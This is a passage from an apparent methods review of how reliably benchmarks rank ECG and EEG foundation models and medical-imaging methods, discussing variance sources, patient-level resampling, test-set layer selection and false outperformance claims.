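The problem is worse where the test set contains few people. On MIT-BIH, a collection of half-hour recordings with a label for every heartbeat, fine-tuned xECG has an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.677, against 0.644 for ST-MEM. The t-test gives p = 0.040, but the test recordings come from 22 people, and a rare type of heartbeat may come largely from one or two of them. In locating heartbeats during exercise, ST-MEM leads xECG by 0.018, with standard deviations of 0.001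 and 0.002, but that test set contains at most eight people.

Some of the gaps between first and second place on BenchECG are large enough that this hardly matters. xECG's linear probe scores 0.856 at detecting sleep apnea (interrupted breathing during sleep) from overnight recordings, and the next best scores 0.648. The test set has only 35 people, but a gap of 0.208 would probably survive resampling them.

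### Where the variance comes from

A method's score has at least four sources of variance:

Var(score) ≈ Var(test cases) + Var(probe training) + Var(data split) + Var(pre-training run)

The sum is approximate because the sources can interact. The table gives rough sizes for ECG encoders with linear probes.

| Source | What changes | Standard deviation in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Which patients the test set contains | About 0.005 on PTB-XL |
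| Probe training | Starting weights and data order | 0.001 or less on PTB-XL |
| Data split | Which people are in the training and validation portions | 0.006 to 0.041 on sleep apnea, together with probe training |
| Pre-training run | The encoder's starting weights and data order | Not measured in these benchmarks |

The figures for the data split also come from BenchECG. The sleep apnea data have no standard validation portion, so Lunelli and colleagues drew a new one for each run. Each probe therefore trained on a different group of people, and because these groups were small, the scores varied far more than on PTB-XL.

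Averaging over five seeds reduces only the variance from probe training. With standard deviations of 0.005 for test cases and 0.0005 for probe training, the total standard deviation falls from 0.00502 to 0.00500. The four extra runs have almost no effect on how well the score predicts performance on new patients.

In Bouthillier and colleagues' 2021 breakdown, resampling the data caused the most variation. For teams without enough compute to repeat everything, they recommended varying as many sources as possible in each run, instead of only the seed. This came closer to the ideal procedure with about 1/51 of the compute. But their language tasks started from BERT, a published pre-trained model that they did not pre-train again, so their breakdown doesn't include variation from the pre-training run either.

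Later work suggests that the sources of variation don't simply add up. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, a seed's advantage on one test set disappears on a second. When that happens, some of the spread between seeds is specific to the test set, and a team that uses only one test set can't tell how much.

Omitting the variation between pre-training runs matters most for claims that one method outperforms another. Suppose that scores vary across repeated pre-training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, the same as from test sampling. A paired comparison cancels much of the noise from test cases but none of the noise from pre-training, because the two encoders come from separate runs. Pre-training alone would then give the difference between two methods a standard deviation of 0.007, and a 95% interval of about 0.014 either side. Most of the leads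 among the best ECG encoders are smaller than that. The 0.005 is only an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower.

### Why hardly anyone repeats the pre-training

The main reason is the computing time that pre-training takes. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, pre-trained one encoder themselves, ECG-CPC. It has 3.8 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while several of its competitors have more than 85 million. Pre-training this compact model took three weeks on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take 15 weeks on the same machine. By contrast, Lunelli and colleagues needed seven minutes to fine-tune xECG on PTB-XL.

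Access to data is another obstacle. The largest dataset behind xECG is available only on request, so an outside team can't simply rerun the training. Developers usually publish one set of weights, and benchmark teams test what they can download. Al-Masud and colleagues say that retraining all the models on one dataset would take too much compute and that they prefer to evaluate models as released.

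Testing the released copy of each model makes sense for a hospital, which will install that same copy, but it gives weaker support for claims about pre-training methods. The computing time needed to repeat pre-training is a real barrier for eight large models, but a less convincing reason not to repeat it for a compact one. Three runs of ECG-CPC would take nine weeks of processor time and give a first estimate of how much its scores depend on luck.

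### A ranking with ties

Al-Masud and colleagues compare eight pre-trained encoders with two networks trained from scratch for each task. The 26 tasks come from 12 datasets and have 1,650 targets in total. The researchers evaluate each encoder by fine-tuning it, by freezing it and training a small attention layer on top, and by freezing it and training a linear probe.

They compare each pair of models with a paired bootstrap of 1,000 resamples and call a difference significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. Models not significantly worse than the best one share first place with it. The best of the remaining models starts the next group, and so on.

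On EchoNext, the benchmark for structural heart disease, for example, ECG-CPC is alone in first place after fine-tuning, with a score of 0.831. Five models with scores from 0.816 to 0.822 share second place, and the next two, at 0.806 and 0.803, share seventh. A conventional table would have listed ten separate positions.

These are the median ranks after fine-tuning for six of the ten models. S4 is one of the two networks without pre-training.

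| Task category | ECGFounder | ECG-JEPA | MERL | ECG-FM | ECG-CPC | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult ECG interpretation | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Child ECG interpretation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart structure and function | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Cardiac diagnoses at discharge | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other diagnoses at discharge | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Acute care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
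| Patient characteristics | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |

ECG-CPC has the best median rank in six of the seven task categories but is alone at the top in only two, heart structure and patient characteristics. That is weaker support than Al-Masud and colleagues suggest when they write that it "dominated 5 of 7 task categories". In acute care, five pre-trained models share first place with S4, so there is no evidence that pre-training helps in that category. In adult ECG interpretation, where most papers compare methods, three methods share the top median rank.

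The table supports some other orderings well. ECG-CPC, ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA often beat S4 on adult ECGs. HuBERT-ECG, a 97-million-parameter encoder, has a median rank of 7 on adult ECGs and 10 in four of the other categories. A large model pre-trained on millions of recordings can therefore do clearly worse than a small one without pre-training.

Ranks with ties can also mislead, because they can place models with nearly equal scores far apart. On PTB, a dataset with only 549 recordings and 22 labels, the top score is 0.725. ECGFounder shares first place with 0.656, while S4 is eighth with 0.654. Presumably the interval for the difference from the top score just includes zero for ECGFounder and just excludes it for S4. This doesn't show that ECGFounder is better than S4. The researchers also mention no correction for the number of comparisons, and ten models form 45 pairs on every task,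 so some of the boundaries between groups are probably due to chance.

For PTB-XL's five broad classes, the bootstrap gives an idea of how large a gap the test set can detect. ECGFounder's fine-tuned score of 0.935 is significantly higher than MERL's 0.930, but not significantly higher than S4's 0.932. If linear probes behave similarly, the 0.002 gap between ECGFounder and xECG in BenchECG is too small to detect, even though it is easily significant in a t-test across seeds.

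### When two benchmarks disagree

Both benchmarks fine-tuned the published ST-MEM encoder on the five broad classes of PTB-XL. In BenchECG, ST-MEM ties for the best score, 0.930. In Al-Masud and colleagues' comparison, it scores 0.901, which ranks last of ten and is significantly below the leaders.

Seeds can't explain a difference of 0.029, since the standard deviation across five runs was 0.001. Test sampling probably doesn't explain it either, because the recordings come from the same dataset. The training recipe probably caused the difference. Al-Masud and colleagues, for example, trained the encoder's layers 10 to 100 times more slowly than the final layer, and found that this helped some networks and harmed others.

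Scores for frozen encoders also vary between studies. ECGFounder's linear probe on these classes scores 0.917 in BenchECG, 0.924 in Al-Masud and colleagues' study and 0.902 in *MS-ECG-FM*. This range of 0.022, for one set of published weights, exceeds the gap between first and fourth place in BenchECG's table. The evaluation method can matter even more. ECG-CPC scores 0.934 on the same task after fine-tuning but 0.863 with a linear probe, which puts it ninth of ten. Al-Masud and colleagues suggest that its pre-training shapes the representation of each short stretch of signal but not the whole-recording average that a linear probe receives.

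In both studies, the benchmark's creators also developed the model that does best overall. People usually know how to get the best out of their own model, so it could have an advantage even if nobody favoured it. Repeating seeds or resampling test cases would not reveal such an advantage.

### Resampling patients instead of recordings

Recordings from the same patient tend to resemble each other, so an encoder that misreads one will often misread the next. For a simple average such as accuracy, with m recordings per patient, the variance is larger than for independent recordings by the factor

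1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results on two recordings of the same patient. A bootstrap that draws individual recordings leaves this factor out, and its standard error is too small by the square root of it. The next table applies the formula to four test sets with two assumed values of ρ.

| Test set | Cases per patient | Factor if ρ = 0.1 | Factor if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
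| PTB-XL, 3,325 recordings | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| MIMIC-IV, 19,972 recordings | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| ChestX-ray14, 25,596 images | 9.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Sleep apnea, one-minute segments | About 500 | 7 | 16 |

The last two columns show how many times larger the correct standard error is. These ratios are calculated for patients who contribute equally, and would be higher if some patients contributed far more than others. They are only a guide for the AUROC. For a paired comparison, the relevant ρ is that of the differences between the two methods, which may be lower.

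Whether an interval treats each recording or each patient as a separate case hardly matters on PTB-XL, but it matters a great deal for chest X-rays. The official test portion of ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, has 25,596 images from only 2,797 patients, because sick patients are X-rayed repeatedly. An interval computed from single images could easily be half as wide as it should be. In the sleep apnea data, treating every minute as a separate case would turn 35 people into more than 17,000 cases.

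*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compares how easily six ECG encoders can be interpreted, not how well they diagnose. Duan trains sparse autoencoders, networks that split an encoder's internal activity into many separate features, and checks how closely single features follow 49 measurements such as heart rate. Duan then resamples whole patients, with all their recordings, from the PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV test sets in the table. Each of the 2,000 resamples uses the same patients for all six encoders, so the comparisons are paired. ECG-JEPA has the highest average correlation, 0.351, with an interval from 0.343 to 0.359, and 13 of the 15 pairwise differences between encoders are significant after correction.

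Duan also runs a separate bootstrap over the three training seeds and the five layers that supplied the features, so readers can see whether a lead depends on the patients or on the seeds and layers. However, the seeds are for training the autoencoders, so the pre-training run stays fixed here as well.

Al-Masud and colleagues don't mention resampling by patient. Their MIMIC-IV tasks draw on 182,076 recordings from 83,736 patients, and if the test set has repeat recordings from the same patients at the same rate, their confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole patients takes little extra work. It can leave rare labels missing from a resample more often, but in *MS-ECG-FM*, which first set aside the rarest labels, this happened in only one of 2,000 resamples.

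### Errors that no interval reveals

While rerunning older encoders for *MS-ECG-FM*, researchers at Apple found a mistake in the files that most earlier papers had used for PTB-XL Sub. The columns for three of the 23 diagnoses were in a different order in the training file than in the validation and test files. These diagnoses were atrioventricular block (a delay or failure in the signal between the heart's upper and lower chambers), enlargement of the right atrium, and non-specific signs of poor blood supply. The evaluation code identified columns by position instead of by name, so it trained a probe on one of these diagnoses and tested it on another.

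The researchers corrected the code and reran the published encoders. PTB-XL Super, which uses the five broad classes, did not have the error, so it serves as a control.

| Method | Sub, as published | Sub, corrected | Super, as published | Super, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
| D-BETA | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| MELP | 0.875 | 0.926 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
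| ECGFounder | 0.880 | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.902 |

Scores on Sub rise by 0.045 to 0.073, while those on Super change by −0.010 to 0.024. Most of the rise on Sub must therefore come from the correction and not from other differences in the rerun. The rise is also about the size expected if three of 23 labels go from chance level, 0.5, to 0.95, which would add 3 × 0.45 / 23, or 0.059, to the macro-AUROC.

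The correction also puts MERL 0.018 ahead of D-BETA. In the published scores, MERL was just behind D-BETA and last of the four. Berger and colleagues' scores of 0.905 for MERL and 0.899 for D-BETA are close to the corrected ones, which suggests that the error did not affect their comparison.

More seeds or bootstrap resamples would not have exposed the mistake, because every run and every resample used the same mismatched files. The intervals would have been narrow but around the wrong value. Results for individual labels would have revealed the problem, since ECG encoders normally detect atrioventricular block with an AUROC above 0.97, and a score near chance would have looked odd. Intervals also don't reveal whether researchers chose their best result on the test set.

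The incomplete downloads that Berger and colleagues corrected had a similar effect. Repeating an experiment on one server would have given consistent scores for the wrong set of recordings. Comparing the number of files with the official total can reveal an incomplete download, provided both counts refer to the same version of the dataset. PTB-XL, for example, has 21,837 recordings in Berger and colleagues' study and 21,799 in BenchECG.

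## EEG models: choosing the best layer on the test set

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers pre-train encoders on thousands of hours of these recordings, then test them on tasks like scoring sleep stages, detecting dementia or identifying imagined movements. An encoder has many layers, and a linear probe can be trained on the output of any of them. If a team probes every layer and reports the best test score, that score is too high on average, because the team used the same data to choose the layer and to evaluate it.

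*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, which Mingyu Jeon, Suwan Cho and Jae Young Suh posted in October 2026, measures this error. The project began after the researchers' own encoder had an AUROC of 0.507, barely above chance, on a test where a far simpler method reached 0.741.

### Six encoders and three controls

Jeon and colleagues tested that encoder and five public ones: LaBraM, CBraMod, EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba. They cut all recordings into five-second windows. These are the five main benchmarks:

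| Benchmark | Task | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 159 windows from four people |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person imagines | 1,152 windows from two people |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person imagines | 2,600 windows from people also in the training data |
| TUSL | Abnormal slowing of brain waves | About 1,500 windows |
| TUAB | Normal or abnormal recording | About 3,900 windows |

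They added four tasks: sleep stages, emotions, imagined movement with the same people in training and test, and the P300, a brief brain response to a stimulus that matters to the person.

The researchers ran the main benchmarks with five seeds and the added tasks with three. On every task, a new seed changes the random weights and the fine-tuning run. On TUSL, TUAB, sleep and emotion, it also changes which people are in the training and test sets. On the other tasks, a probe on a frozen, pre-trained encoder therefore gets the same score with every seed, and the researchers report it without an error bar.

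The study has three controls:

- **An untrained twin.** This is each encoder's own architecture with random weights.
- **A band-power baseline.** The probe sees only the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each electrode.
- **A layer chosen on validation data.** The researchers pick the layer with the best validation score and only then look at its test score.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

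Suppose an encoder has two equally good layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.80. Luck with the test cases either adds 0.02 to a layer's score or subtracts 0.02, with equal probability and independently for each layer. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

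Each layer averages 0.80, but the higher of the two scores averages 0.81 because it is too low only when both layers score too low. With three layers, all three score too low one time in eight, and the highest score averages 0.815.

For noise that follows a normal distribution, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as

σ × m_N

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two layers and 1.63 for twelve, the number that Jeon and colleagues probed in their own encoder. With σ = 0.02, choosing among twelve equally good layers adds 0.033.

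As in a paired comparison, luck that all the layers share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which halves it at ρ = 0.75. The overestimate also shrinks if one layer is truly much better than the rest, because that layer would score highest regardless of luck. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the largest bias with small samples, large noise and near-ties.

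An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct this bias. A bootstrap that resamples the test cases but keeps the chosen layer measures how much that layer's score varies around a value that is already too high. With twelve equally good layers and independent errors, an interval of ±1.96σ around the best score contains the true value only if all twelve errors are below 1.96σ. The chance of that is 0.975¹², or 74%, instead of the stated 95%, and nearly all the intervals that miss are too high.

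Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed a correction that gives valid intervals for a selected winner and adapts to the amount of selection bias. Choosing the layer on validation data is simpler. If a layer scored well on the validation cases partly by luck, there is no particular reason to expect the same luck on the test cases.

### What changed when validation data chose the layer

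Jeon and colleagues define a selection penalty for each encoder and benchmark:

penalty = (highest test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer with the best validation score)

They computed it for 36 combinations: six encoders, each pre-trained and untrained, on the three main benchmarks that don't overlap with the pre-training data. The average is 0.034, more than twice KED's lead over MERL on PTB-XL Sub. The largest is 0.191, for the pre-trained EEGPT on APAVA. Averaging the published values by benchmark gives:

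| Benchmark | Pre-trained encoders | Untrained encoders |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| BCI IV 2a | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Lee2019 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| All three | 0.047 | 0.021 |

APAVA accounts for most of the total. It has four test subjects, and all of a subject's samples have the same label (Alzheimer's disease or not), so a layer that happens to misclassify one person can get a quarter of the test set wrong. BCI IV 2a has only two test subjects, but each imagines all four movements, so each subject's samples cover all four labels.

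The penalty is more than twice as large for pre-trained encoders as for untrained ones. Choosing the layer on test data would therefore have overstated the benefit of pre-training by about 0.026 here, even with the same procedure for both. That figure is rough because it comes from only 18 values for each kind of encoder, and APAVA dominates the result.

Layer-wise studies often test whether a middle layer is better than the last one. If the layer is chosen on the test set, it can never score below the last layer, because the last layer is one of the candidates. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the best layer appeared to beat the last one when chosen on the test set but scored more than 0.01 below it when chosen on validation data. For LuMamba on APAVA, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. A real lead remained in 11 combinations. The largest, 0.202, was for the researchers' own encoder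 on Lee2019, but an untrained version of that encoder shows almost the same lead, 0.183, so the architecture explains most of it.

Only part of the 0.034 is inflation, because validation data are noisy too, and choosing a layer with them sometimes gives one that really is worse. LuMamba would have done better on APAVA if the researchers had used its last layer. On average, the best layer's true score lies between the two scores that the formula subtracts.

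### How often an untrained encoder does as well

These are the differences between pre-trained and untrained encoders on the added tasks, with the layer chosen on validation data. The metrics differ between columns, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Encoder | P300 | Sleep stages | Emotion | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | +0.065 | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.057 |
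| LaBraM | +0.058 | +0.048 | +0.032 | +0.052 |
| EEGPT | −0.052 | −0.033 | −0.003 | −0.100 |
| LUNA | +0.046 | −0.024 | −0.008 | −0.028 |
| LuMamba | +0.047 | −0.035 | −0.005 | not run |
| Researchers' own | +0.032 | +0.006 | +0.005 | +0.005 |

The untrained twin matches or beats the pre-trained encoder in 9 of 23 cases, including half of the sleep cases and half of the emotion cases. The results are more consistent by encoder than by task, since pre-training helps CBraMod and LaBraM on all four tasks and hurts EEGPT on all four.

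The emotion results are weak evidence on whether pre-training helps. Nearly all the scores are between 0.14 and 0.17, and guessing gives about 0.125, so a tie between an untrained encoder and a pre-trained one shows only that both are poor.

The untrained twin's weights are random, so its score varies from one draw to another. Two draws differed by 0.030 on average, but the largest difference was 0.115, for LaBraM on APAVA, where one draw scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. The untrained scores in the table above depend less on any one draw because they are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.024. CBraMod's gain of 0.135 on sleep is much larger than that variation.

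Band power is often a stronger baseline than the untrained twin. It beats every encoder on emotion and imagined movement. When the same people are in training and test, it reaches an accuracy of about 0.51, against 0.37 for the best encoder. On sleep, five of the six encoders beat band power, but three of those five score lower than their untrained twins, so their lead over band power is not evidence that pre-training helped.

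### Fine-tuning gains and the spread between seeds

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned every encoder and an untrained copy of it on the five main benchmarks, with five seeds each. Pre-training improved the average score in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but only 5 of those gains exceed twice their standard deviation across seeds. One loss, LUNA's −0.290 on APAVA, is also larger than twice its standard deviation.

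The researchers call this threshold a heuristic and not a corrected test. With five seeds, a rank test can't reach the usual 0.05 significance level for any single pair. Even if the pre-trained encoder wins with all five seeds, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625.

The threshold is strict as a test of whether the average gain is above zero. A standard 95% interval for the mean of five paired differences excludes zero once the mean exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations. By that measure there are seven gains and two losses, and five of these nine differences remain significant after correction for 30 comparisons. The other pairs are mostly inconclusive. If pre-training had no effect and each pair were equally likely to favor either side, 23 or more positive differences out of 30 would occur about 0.3% of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence because the pairs share datasets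 and encoders, but "5 of 30" makes pre-training look less useful than it probably is.

The five clear gains aren't equally convincing. Two are on TUAB, which overlaps with most of the pre-training data. Two are from the researchers' own encoder on APAVA and BCI IV 2a, whose test sets contain four and two people, respectively. The spread between seeds doesn't reflect how much those results depend on which people were in the test set. CBraMod's gain of 0.237 on Lee2019 is the most convincing. Results from a single seed can be very misleading. LaBraM loses 0.060 on TUSL with one seed but gains 0.059 on average over five.

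### Larger comparisons

Six encoders and one dataset per added task are a small sample. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski, 2026) compared 23 frozen encoders with untrained copies on 34 datasets. It reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels and is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task family | Average gain from pre-training (kappa) |
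|---|---|
| Sleep staging | +0.162 |
| Clinical classification | +0.105 |
| Responses to flickering lights | +0.055 |
| Imagined movement | +0.029 |
| Event-related potentials, such as the P300 | −0.002 |

The 95% intervals come from resampling both encoders and datasets, which suits a claim about pre-training in general. Only the intervals for sleep and clinical tasks exclude zero, which is good evidence that pre-training helps on those tasks. But when both classifiers also receive classical measurements such as power spectra, the average gain across the five families falls from 0.070 to 0.002. Most of what the encoders contribute to these predictions is therefore available without pre-training.

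The pattern is almost the opposite of Jeon and colleagues' results, where five of six encoders gain on the P300 and half lose on sleep. This may be because Jeon and colleagues tested the P300 on people who were also in the training data, while Maye-Lasserre and colleagues always tested on new people. Another possible reason is that datasets within a task family differ, in which case one per family is too few.

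The best results for pre-training come from fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pre-trained models and trained the same ten architectures from scratch. All ten did better with pre-training. The average gain rose from 0.4% with 2% of the training labels to 8.2% with all of them, so pre-training helped least when labels were scarcest, the reverse of the ECG results for D-BETA. The researchers also pre-trained REVE-base on six amounts of EEG, from 600 to 30,000 hours. Over that range, scores after fine-tuning rose by 4.2 percentage points on new people and by 6.7 points on people in the training data. Each amount had only one pre-training run, but a lucky seed is unlikely to explain a steady rise over six amounts.

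Results for hospital data are more mixed. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested five encoders on six tasks. These are the AUROCs for REVE on three of them:

| Task | Pre-trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting seizures in 23 children (CHB-MIT) | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia | 0.767 | 0.574 |
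| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) | 0.570 | 0.667 |

Three untrained models with different random weights scored between 0.687 and 0.696 on the seizure task, so that gain probably didn't come from a lucky draw of weights.

The loss on CAUEEG, a Korean hospital dataset, is harder to interpret. The encoders received the recordings in volts, without rescaling, although REVE normally receives standardised signals. EEG voltages are a few hundred-thousandths of a volt, and a pre-trained encoder may perform worse than an untrained one on inputs so far from its training data.

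Zare credits pre-training with an advantage only if the encoder beats the best classical method, a paired confidence interval supports the lead, the test data don't overlap with the pre-training data, and the encoder passes checks with random weights and shuffled labels. No task meets all four conditions. For seizures, REVE leads the strongest classical method by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. The result is inconclusive, although most of the interval is above zero. Zare also chose this classical method after seeing the results, which may have inflated its score and understated REVE's lead.

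### Whether a linear probe is a fair test

Developers of EEG encoders could object that many of these models are meant for fine-tuning, so a linear probe on frozen weights would not test them as they are intended to be used.

Rankings change depending on whether models are linearly probed or fine-tuned. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) compared ten models on 58 tasks from 54 datasets. With linear probes, BrainOmni has the best average rank, followed by CBraMod and REVE. After fine-tuning, the main text lists CBraMod, LaBraM and FEMBA as the top models, while an appendix lists LaBraM, NeuroLM and FEMBA. BrainOmni is on neither list. Nine of the ten fine-tuned models beat EEGNet and seven beat EEGConformer, both small networks trained from scratch. With frozen encoders, only five beat EEGConformer. Neither network is one of the ten models with the pre-training removed, so these comparisons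 don't isolate the effect of pre-training.

Average ranks also don't show how large the leads are. On ThingsEEG2, a two-class task, BrainOmni comes first with a balanced accuracy of 0.504, and eight of the ten models score exactly 0.500, which is chance. On FACED, an emotion dataset, CBraMod scores 0.481 and BrainOmni 0.204. First place on either dataset counts the same in the average. Some of the test sets are also tiny. The Parkinson's dataset has 31 people, and Lu and colleagues hold out a tenth of them, so the ranking in each run depends on about three people.

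The objection is therefore right about rankings. The order of frozen encoders is a poor guide to their order after fine-tuning. In Jeon and colleagues' study, their own encoder has the highest frozen score on Lee2019, at 0.709, but after fine-tuning it scores 0.515 and CBraMod scores 0.848.

It is weaker as a defence of pre-training. Fine-tuning improves untrained networks too, so a higher score after fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the pre-trained weights. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues fine-tuned REVE-base, kappa rose by 0.05 for the pre-trained version and 0.06 for the untrained one, so the gap barely changed. They keep encoders frozen in their main comparison to separate what the encoder learned in pre-training from what it would learn from the labels.

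The main problem doesn't seem to be that the probe is too simple, either. When Jeon and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network, the last layer's score rose by more than 0.03 in at most one of 18 cases. A trainable attention layer did worse than the linear probe in all six cases they tried. Fine-tuning doesn't always beat a linear probe either. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a benchmark of EEG models, Neuro-GPT's score on imagined movements from nine people is 48.2% with a linear probe and 47.0% after fine-tuning.

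Evaluating frozen representations and fine-tuning sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether pre-training helps. On APAVA, with all the training labels, LUNA's frozen representation is at least as good as that of an untrained copy of the model, but after fine-tuning the pre-trained version scores much lower than the untrained one. It still scored lower, by 0.124 to 0.287, when both versions used the same learning rate, at each of three rates. All these runs used the same four test subjects.

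## How often medical-imaging papers claim a lead their test sets cannot support

The ECG and EEG studies reran published encoders to check their rankings. Nobody reruns most new methods, so readers have only the results table in the paper. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined such results across a whole conference. For each paper that gave enough information, they estimated the probability that the runner-up is actually at least as good as the winner. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers.

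### What the papers reported

The survey covers 347 of the 730 papers accepted in 2023 by MICCAI, a leading medical-imaging conference that received more than 2,300 submissions that year. Classification models assign an image to a category and are usually scored by accuracy. Segmentation models outline an organ or a tumour and are usually scored by the Dice coefficient. This is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect outline scores 1.

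The papers propose new methods of all kinds, not only for pre-training, but they support their claims with the same sort of table.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Papers that tested significance | 13% | 10% |
| Median gap between first and second | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Middle half of test sets | 98 to 4,970 images | 25 to 223 images |

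More than 80% of the papers claimed outperformance, and more than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Only five segmentation papers, and no classification papers, reported a standard deviation from an independent test set.

A year earlier, the same group found in *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) that only one of the 221 segmentation papers reported confidence intervals. They reconstructed intervals for 77 papers and found a median width of 0.03, three times the median lead. In 64.9% of those papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the winner's interval.

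That last figure is only an approximate test of the lead, because both methods were scored on the same images, and pairing their scores reduces the standard error of the difference. But if the two methods' Dice scores have a correlation of 0.67, the value the group later assumed, that standard error is still 81% of the standard error of a single score.

The only later counts are for surgical papers. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, found confidence intervals in one of 46 surgical papers at MICCAI 2023 and in one of 89 at MICCAI 2025. Over the same two years, the median test set shrank from 22 videos to 10. There is no sign of improvement in these papers, though they may not be typical of the conference.

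### The probability of a false outperformance claim

Christodoulou and colleagues define the probability of a false claim as the probability, given the reported results, that the second-ranked method's true performance equals or exceeds the first-ranked method's. A p-value is instead the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the first-ranked method were no better.

Take an invented classification paper with 500 test images, in which method A has an accuracy of 0.89 and method B 0.88.

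| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 417 | 28 |
| A wrong | 23 | 32 |

On 449 images, the methods are both right or both wrong. A's lead comes from the other 51, where A alone is right on 28 and B alone on 23. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these images, and 51 tosses of a fair coin often split at least that unevenly.

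The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes what one believes before seeing the data. The researchers use a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four shares in the table as equally plausible. Let x_A be the number of images that only A gets right and x_B the number that only B gets right. After updating on the data, A's share of the disagreements follows a beta distribution with parameters x_A + 1 and x_B + 1. The probability of a false claim is the probability that this share is at most one half. The researchers estimate it with random draws, but it exactly equals the probability that x_A + x_B + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at least x_A + 1 heads. When x_A is 28 and x_B is 23, the probability is 24%.

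Papers almost never report x_A and x_B. One can recover them from the two accuracies, the number of test images n, and one more number, the share c of images that both methods get right:

x_A = n(accuracy of A − c)

x_B = n(accuracy of B − c)

Christodoulou and colleagues call c the congruence of the two models. In the example it is 417/500, or 0.834. If the accuracies stay fixed, a higher congruence means the models disagree less often, so the gap between their accuracies is less noisy.

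An approximation shows how the size of the test set enters. On each image, A's result minus B's is 1, −1 or 0. The average of these values is the gap g, and the average of their squares is the share d of images on which exactly one method is right. The standard error of the gap is therefore

SE = √((d − g²) / n)

With a gap of 0.01 and disagreement on 10% of images, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | Probability that the order is wrong |
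|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 2% |

For segmentation, each image has a Dice score for each method, and the formula uses their means, their standard deviations s_A and s_B across images, and their correlation r:

P(false claim) = T(−√n × (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B))

T is the cumulative Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal unless n is small. The correlation r has the same role here as congruence. The researchers again use a flat prior for the mean difference.

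Most papers leave out the standard deviations too. The group estimates them from the mean Dice score D, in percent, with a curve fitted to the results of 19 methods in an earlier competition:

log(s) = 2.031 + 0.0726D − 0.0008D²

This gives a standard deviation of roughly 15 points at a mean of 80 and 8 points at a mean of 90. So if two methods score about 80, differ by 1 point and have scores with a correlation of 0.67, the probability of a false claim is 26% with 62 test images and 2% with 620.

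### What the survey found

The calculation requires a separate test set of known size and an accuracy or mean Dice score for at least two methods. Only about a third of the classification papers and three fifths of the segmentation papers met these conditions.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers assessed | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

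If the 43 surveyed papers are a representative sample of similar papers, the 95% confidence interval around 86% runs from about 73% to 93%.

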